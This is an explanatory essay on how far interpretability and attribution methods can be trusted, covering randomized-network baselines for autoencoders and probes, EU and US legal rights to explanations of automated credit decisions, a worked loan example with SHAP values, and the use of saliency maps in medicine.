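The scores for the trained and randomized versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control's scores were near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activity of randomized models about as well as that of trained ones, by several standard measures. The difference between the trained and randomized models' scores shrank as model size increased.

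The control suggests why. In a randomized model, "papers" still starts from the same vector each time it appears, and random layers don't erase that regularity. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, a layer that multiplies it by a random matrix $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$. The directions change, but the sparse features $z$ remain for an autoencoder to find. Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with non-linear layers may even make activity sparser. They did not establish how much each effect contributes in a real transformer.

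Latents from randomized models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. Its automatic description was nouns for people or entities with authority or possessions, which missed the much simpler rule that it responded to "Stark". In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if the concepts became more abstract. In the largest model, only the trained version had latents that responded to many different tokens and still got high description scores.

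Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder's latents reflect learned computation. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

Those who replied mostly dispute how much this changes. In a thread titled *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one commenter points out that the AI company Anthropic had already tried autoencoders on a random one-layer model in 2023. Many of the features responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. The commenter adds that single-token features are the easiest to describe, which would explain the high scores. Another commenter blames the evaluation methods and bets that features from random networks are much worse in quality.

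These replies are consistent with the measurements by Heap and colleagues, who also found simpler features in random models. The objection weakens the main comparison between autoencoders on trained and random networks, but it is also further reason not to treat the average score as proof of quality.

### Randomizing the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed the directions $d_j$ at random values (a frozen decoder). In another they fixed the weights that decide which latents respond to which text (a frozen encoder). In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results for two autoencoder designs, mostly on the language model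 Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Success at editing facts (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Another test predicts a concept, such as sentiment, from a single latent. The autoencoder with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained autoencoder, and the one with a frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

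They conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders on all the standard measures. This is too strong for the fully frozen versions, which did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen version came close, but it is far from random, because it had plenty of room to learn. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, like Gemma's, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

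Their artificial data give stronger evidence, because they generated the activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activity well without finding the correct features.

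Comparisons between training runs also need a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* trained autoencoders from different random seeds and compared their directions. With limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have settled even when the similarity between runs was within 1.5 per cent of the similarity between random directions.

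### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, which made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, found apparent responses in its brain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers make similar mistakes when they explain networks without checking what the same method finds in a random one.

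The paper proposes a formal test. Compute a statistic $T$ for the explanation of the trained network, such as its accuracy. Repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomized networks and calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 randomized networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomized networks are enough to get $\hat p$ below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

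The researchers tried this on *probes*, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations:

| Property | Network | Result against randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | no layer distinguishable from random, though all beat guessing |
| Part of speech | BERT | only the middle layers did better |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | final layers did better |

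BERT may still represent sentiment despite the first result. Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector, so a probe can learn that reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative. The test measures what training added to the information already in the words. For the place names, the randomized networks kept their trained embeddings, which already contained a good deal of geographic information, so that comparison measures only the contribution of the later layers.

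Some ways of repeating an analysis on many randomized copies take little compute, even for a large model. Researchers can shuffle the labels or apply a random rotation to one layer's activations, neither of which requires retraining the model. These controls test different things, so researchers have to report which one they used.

Beating random networks is also a weak test of an explanation. Suppose a network has two internal pathways, each of which copies the input, and the output is 1 if either pathway is 1. An explanation that keeps only the first pathway reproduces every output, and so does one that keeps only the second. Comparing them with random networks doesn't distinguish between them. Switching on either pathway while the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both can affect the output.

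### Using the test on token attributions

The statistic that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests for attributions can fail a faithful method. It measures how well attribution scores correlate with the actual effects of interventions. If the intervention is deleting a token, the occlusion score is the effect itself. The correlation is then 1 in the trained network and in every random one, so $\hat p$ is always 1. Occlusion would fail the test even though it described each network correctly, since a random network also responds to its input and a faithful attribution should reflect that response.

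Comparing the attributions themselves, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps, avoids this problem. A researcher only has to keep the prompt and answer fixed while randomizing the weights. The earlier result for BERT is encouraging, but BERT was classifying single sentences, so the result doesn't establish what happens when a model writes several paragraphs and draws on its own earlier words.

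Outsiders can't run the test on a model with closed weights, but they can randomize a small open model and compute its attributions for the same prompt and answer. If its ranking closely matches the closed model's, the scores may reflect the text more than anything the closed model learned. A difference would be harder to interpret, because the two models also differ in architecture.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Heap and colleagues tested randomized transformers only up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the dead salmon test covers only BERT and a Pythia model with 160 million. The description scores became less informative as the models grew, so a measure that works on a small model needs to be checked again on a large one.

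## What can a lender, doctor or regulator rely on an attribution for?

A lender can use an attribution to draft its reasons for refusing a loan, provided it checks them against the model. It can't use an attribution to tell the applicant what to change, or to show that her sex played no part in the decision. A doctor can use a saliency map to decide which parts of an X-ray to look at again, and a regulator can treat a suspicious attribution score as grounds for an investigation. European and American law both require explanations of some automated decisions, but neither prescribes SHAP, LIME or any other method.

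### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing.

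That explanation was easy to understand, but it contradicted the decision. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the intervals within which different data got the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

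The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, adds that she must be able to understand which data the company used and how it used them.

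The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model, so a sensible-looking list of factors isn't enough if the model relied on others. The Court's example also concerns the effect of changing the data, which SHAP and integrated gradients can't be relied on to predict. A lender can find that effect by running the model again with altered data. The ruling doesn't rule out attributions, but the result of such a rerun is closer to what the Court described than a bare list of SHAP scores.

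A company can't refuse an explanation merely by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. With that information, a court might be able to check whether an attribution fits the model, which an applicant can't do when she sees only her own decision.

### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right, the *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The affected person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

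The right to explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act does not apply where other EU law already provides one, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. AlgoSoc therefore expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. An attribution that omits the baseline would be unlikely to meet that standard.

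The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), though a later amendment has made this less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the amended *Article 113* postpones most of the duties for high-risk systems of this kind, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the amendments leave the dates of other duties unchanged.

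A lender could still object that the rule classifying its system as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III and doesn't apply until December 2027. Until somebody settles that question, an applicant whose refusal was fully automated has a safer claim under the GDPR.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

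The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, the CFPB held that lenders can't excuse themselves by saying their technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. The CFPB added in a footnote that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and that this may be impossible for some models. In Circular 2023-03, it warned lenders against ticking reasons on a sample form when those weren't the real ones.

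CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) points out that the bureau did not question their content or conclusions in the notice. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", in a passage quoted by America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the Act or the regulation, so a lender with an opaque model must still give the applicant accurate reasons, though it no longer has the bureau's account of what that involves.

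### One refused loan

The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a points system to choose the reasons for a denial. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. For an additive model, these shortfalls are exactly the negative SHAP values computed with the same group as background data.

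Suppose a lender requires 60 points and awards them as follows:

- one point per $1,000 of income, up to 50;
- 20 points for having no missed payments in the past two years;
- 10 points for at least a year in the current job;
- two points for each year since the applicant opened her oldest account, up to 30.

An applicant gets 52 points, and the lender refuses her.

| Factor | Her record | Points | SHAP value against people who just passed | SHAP value against all applicants | Change that would be enough by itself |
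|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $30,000 | 30 | +2 | −7 | $8,000 more |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −16 | −13 | none instead of two |
| Time in job | 10 months | 0 | −8 | −6 | two more months |
| Oldest account | 11 years | 22 | +12 | +10 | four more years |

Applicants who just passed average 62 points, and all applicants average 68. The SHAP values add up to −10 with the first group as background and −16 with the second, as completeness requires. The lender would list missed payments and time in job using the first group, and missed payments, income and time in job using the second. Both lists are accurate, and the commentary permits either method.

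The applicant can use the list for one thing, which is finding errors in the lender's records. If missed payments are on the list but she has never missed one, she knows the records are wrong and can ask for a correction. This requires only that the listed reasons are factors the model really used.

The attribution is a poor guide to what the applicant should do next. Missed payments come first on both lists, but having one fewer would add no points. Her quickest remedy is to wait two months, until she has been in her job for a year, but that can't be read from the SHAP value of −8. If the lender required five years in the job instead, and narrowly approved applicants still averaged 8 points for time in the job, her SHAP value would be the same but she would have to wait more than four years. Income isn't on the first list, although earning $8,000 more would get her the loan.

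The last column comes from running the model with one factor changed, and it is close to the information the Court of Justice had in mind. But it describes only the current scorecard, which the lender may replace before the applicant reapplies.

The SHAP values also don't show whether her sex mattered. The scorecard has no column for sex, so an interventional SHAP value for it would be zero. Suppose that 70 per cent of male applicants and 50 per cent of female applicants have been in their jobs for at least a year, perhaps because more of the women have recently returned from a career break. Men then average 7 points for this factor and women 5. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 6, so our applicant gets −6, just as she would if both sexes averaged 6. As in the postcode example, finding the gap requires comparing outcomes.

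An applicant may also be unable to use the reasons given, even if they are accurate. Popoola and Sheppard call for explanations that all groups can understand and act on equally well, and report that no existing metric measures whether they can.

SHAP fits the commentary closely only if the scorecard is additive. If the effect of income depends on debt, neither factor has its own points. In that case, a lender that uses SHAP scores as its reasons should at least check that changing the listed factors changes the model's output.

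### What a doctor can use

Article 86 of the AI Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and emergency triage. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which counts as high-risk by another route, as a medical device. The GDPR right is also unlikely to help a patient whose doctor really makes the decision.

A saliency map can direct a radiologist to a region she might have missed, but it doesn't show what the model found there. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam call this the interpretability gap: a bright patch over part of a lung may contain both the sign of pneumonia and something irrelevant, and the doctor tends to assume the model used the part she would have used. They recommend relying on thorough validation instead of explanations of individual predictions.

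That advice fits the randomized study in which heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. To decide whether to trust a prediction, a radiologist needs to know how often the model is right on similar patients and machines, which the hospital can measure before it starts using the software. Even if the map is blank, she should still read the whole X-ray herself.

### Using a model that needs no explanation

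Cynthia Rudin rejects post-hoc explanations for decisions like these. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a model everywhere would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If explanations are right in 90 per cent of cases, a person who receives one doesn't know whether hers is among the 10 per cent that are wrong.

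The example of the refused loan supports her argument, because the applicant could learn everything useful, including the two-month wait, from the scorecard itself. The SHAP values only made this information harder to see.

Rudin reports that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features, once somebody has prepared the data properly. She also expects that where many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. People who defend complicated models usually argue that they are more accurate, and that inaccurate models hurt people too. For a lender that makes 10,000 loans a year, lowering the default rate by one percentage point prevents 100 defaults. Rudin answers that people often assume complicated models are more accurate without measuring it.

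Cynthia Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable model predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, about as accurately as the commercial COMPAS system. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Anyone can see that the first rule depends on sex. No attribution can show what a black box depends on with that much certainty, although being able to read the rules doesn't settle whether a court should use them.

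Rudin would bar black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. She also proposes a milder rule that anyone who sells a black box must report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The case for the milder rule is strong in lending, because the comparison takes little work and would show whether the black box is more accurate. Her argument is weaker for X-rays. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule can't be built from pixels. Some networks justify their answers by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but a person can't follow every step of the comparison.

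People can also misread an interpretable model. In the earlier lorry example, someone reading the formula might think that a high empty weight predicts a small load, when the model only subtracts it from the total weight. But they can see the whole formula and work out their mistake.

### When the two sides want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues object to attributions for reasons that depend less on the particular method. They consider cases where the parties giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. For example, a refused loan applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, which the lender would prefer she didn't have.

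The lender chooses the explanation method, its settings and the baseline. A complicated model usually has no agreed correct attribution, so the lender can pick the most convenient version without saying anything false. In the loan example, a lender that didn't want to discuss income could use people who narrowly passed as the baseline, and income would disappear from the list. The applicant has no way to notice this. A regulator with access to the model could notice, but could also test the model directly and would hardly need the attribution.

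This argument is strong because it applies even when the model isn't disguised and the lender is honest. Popoola and Sheppard similarly describe fairwashing as a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations. The argument also applies to the alternative the Court of Justice suggested. A lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she needs to earn $8,000 more and leave out the two-month wait.

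Lawmakers could reduce this freedom by prescribing a method and a baseline, and the commentary on Regulation B goes some way towards that for points systems. Lists from different lenders would then be easier to compare, and an examiner could recompute them. But a dishonest lender could design its model around a fixed method, so regulators would still need to examine the decisions themselves.

### Conditions for a cooperative developer

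These objections don't apply to an engineer who uses attributions to look for mistakes in her own model, because she gains nothing by choosing a flattering baseline. The best case for attributions is that they are easy to produce, can reveal a fault such as the model's reliance on the watermark in the horse pictures, and do no harm if people treat them as suggestions to test.

Even then, colleagues need to know how she produced the scores. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices and propose a ten-item reporting checklist so that studies state such assumptions. The choices translate into questions that a lender could answer on one page:

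| Choice | Question | Answer for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | The program fills it in from the background, ignoring the known features |
| Reference | Compared with what? | People who just passed |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | Not needed for SHAP; a straight line for integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | Not needed for exact SHAP; set by the kernel width in LIME |
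| Conservation rule | What quantity passes from layer to layer? | Not needed for SHAP; needed for LRP |

Only the first two matter here, and the second determines whether income appears among the reasons. Reporting these choices lets someone with access to the model reproduce the scores, but the scores may still be unsuitable for a particular use. The developer should therefore also state the question she wants to answer and run a check that could show that the answer is wrong.

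The check itself needs care. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a single "Trust Score" for explanations and try it on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records. Half the score measures how stable the attributions are when the input changes slightly. The other half, *fidelity*, masks the top $k$ features and compares the new output with the old:

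$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

Here $x_{\setminus k}$ is the input after masking, and a tiny constant in the denominator is left out. If masking changes nothing, $F_k$ is 1, and if it lowers an output of 0.9 to 0.1, $F_k$ is 0.11. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the score the opposite way, taking a value near 1 as evidence that masking the top features noticeably shifts the prediction.

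The stability half also has a weakness, because scores that are always zero are perfectly stable. For some records, SHAP gave every feature of an overconfident model a score of zero, and that model's SHAP explanations had the highest stability of all the original models, 0.978.

The mistake in the fidelity formula reverses the ranking of LIME and SHAP for the neural network. LIME's Trust Score is 0.812 and SHAP's is 0.729, but masking LIME's top three features changed the output by only 1.6 per cent on average, compared with 16 per cent for SHAP's. If fidelity were reversed to match its intended meaning, SHAP would score about 0.47 and LIME about 0.43.
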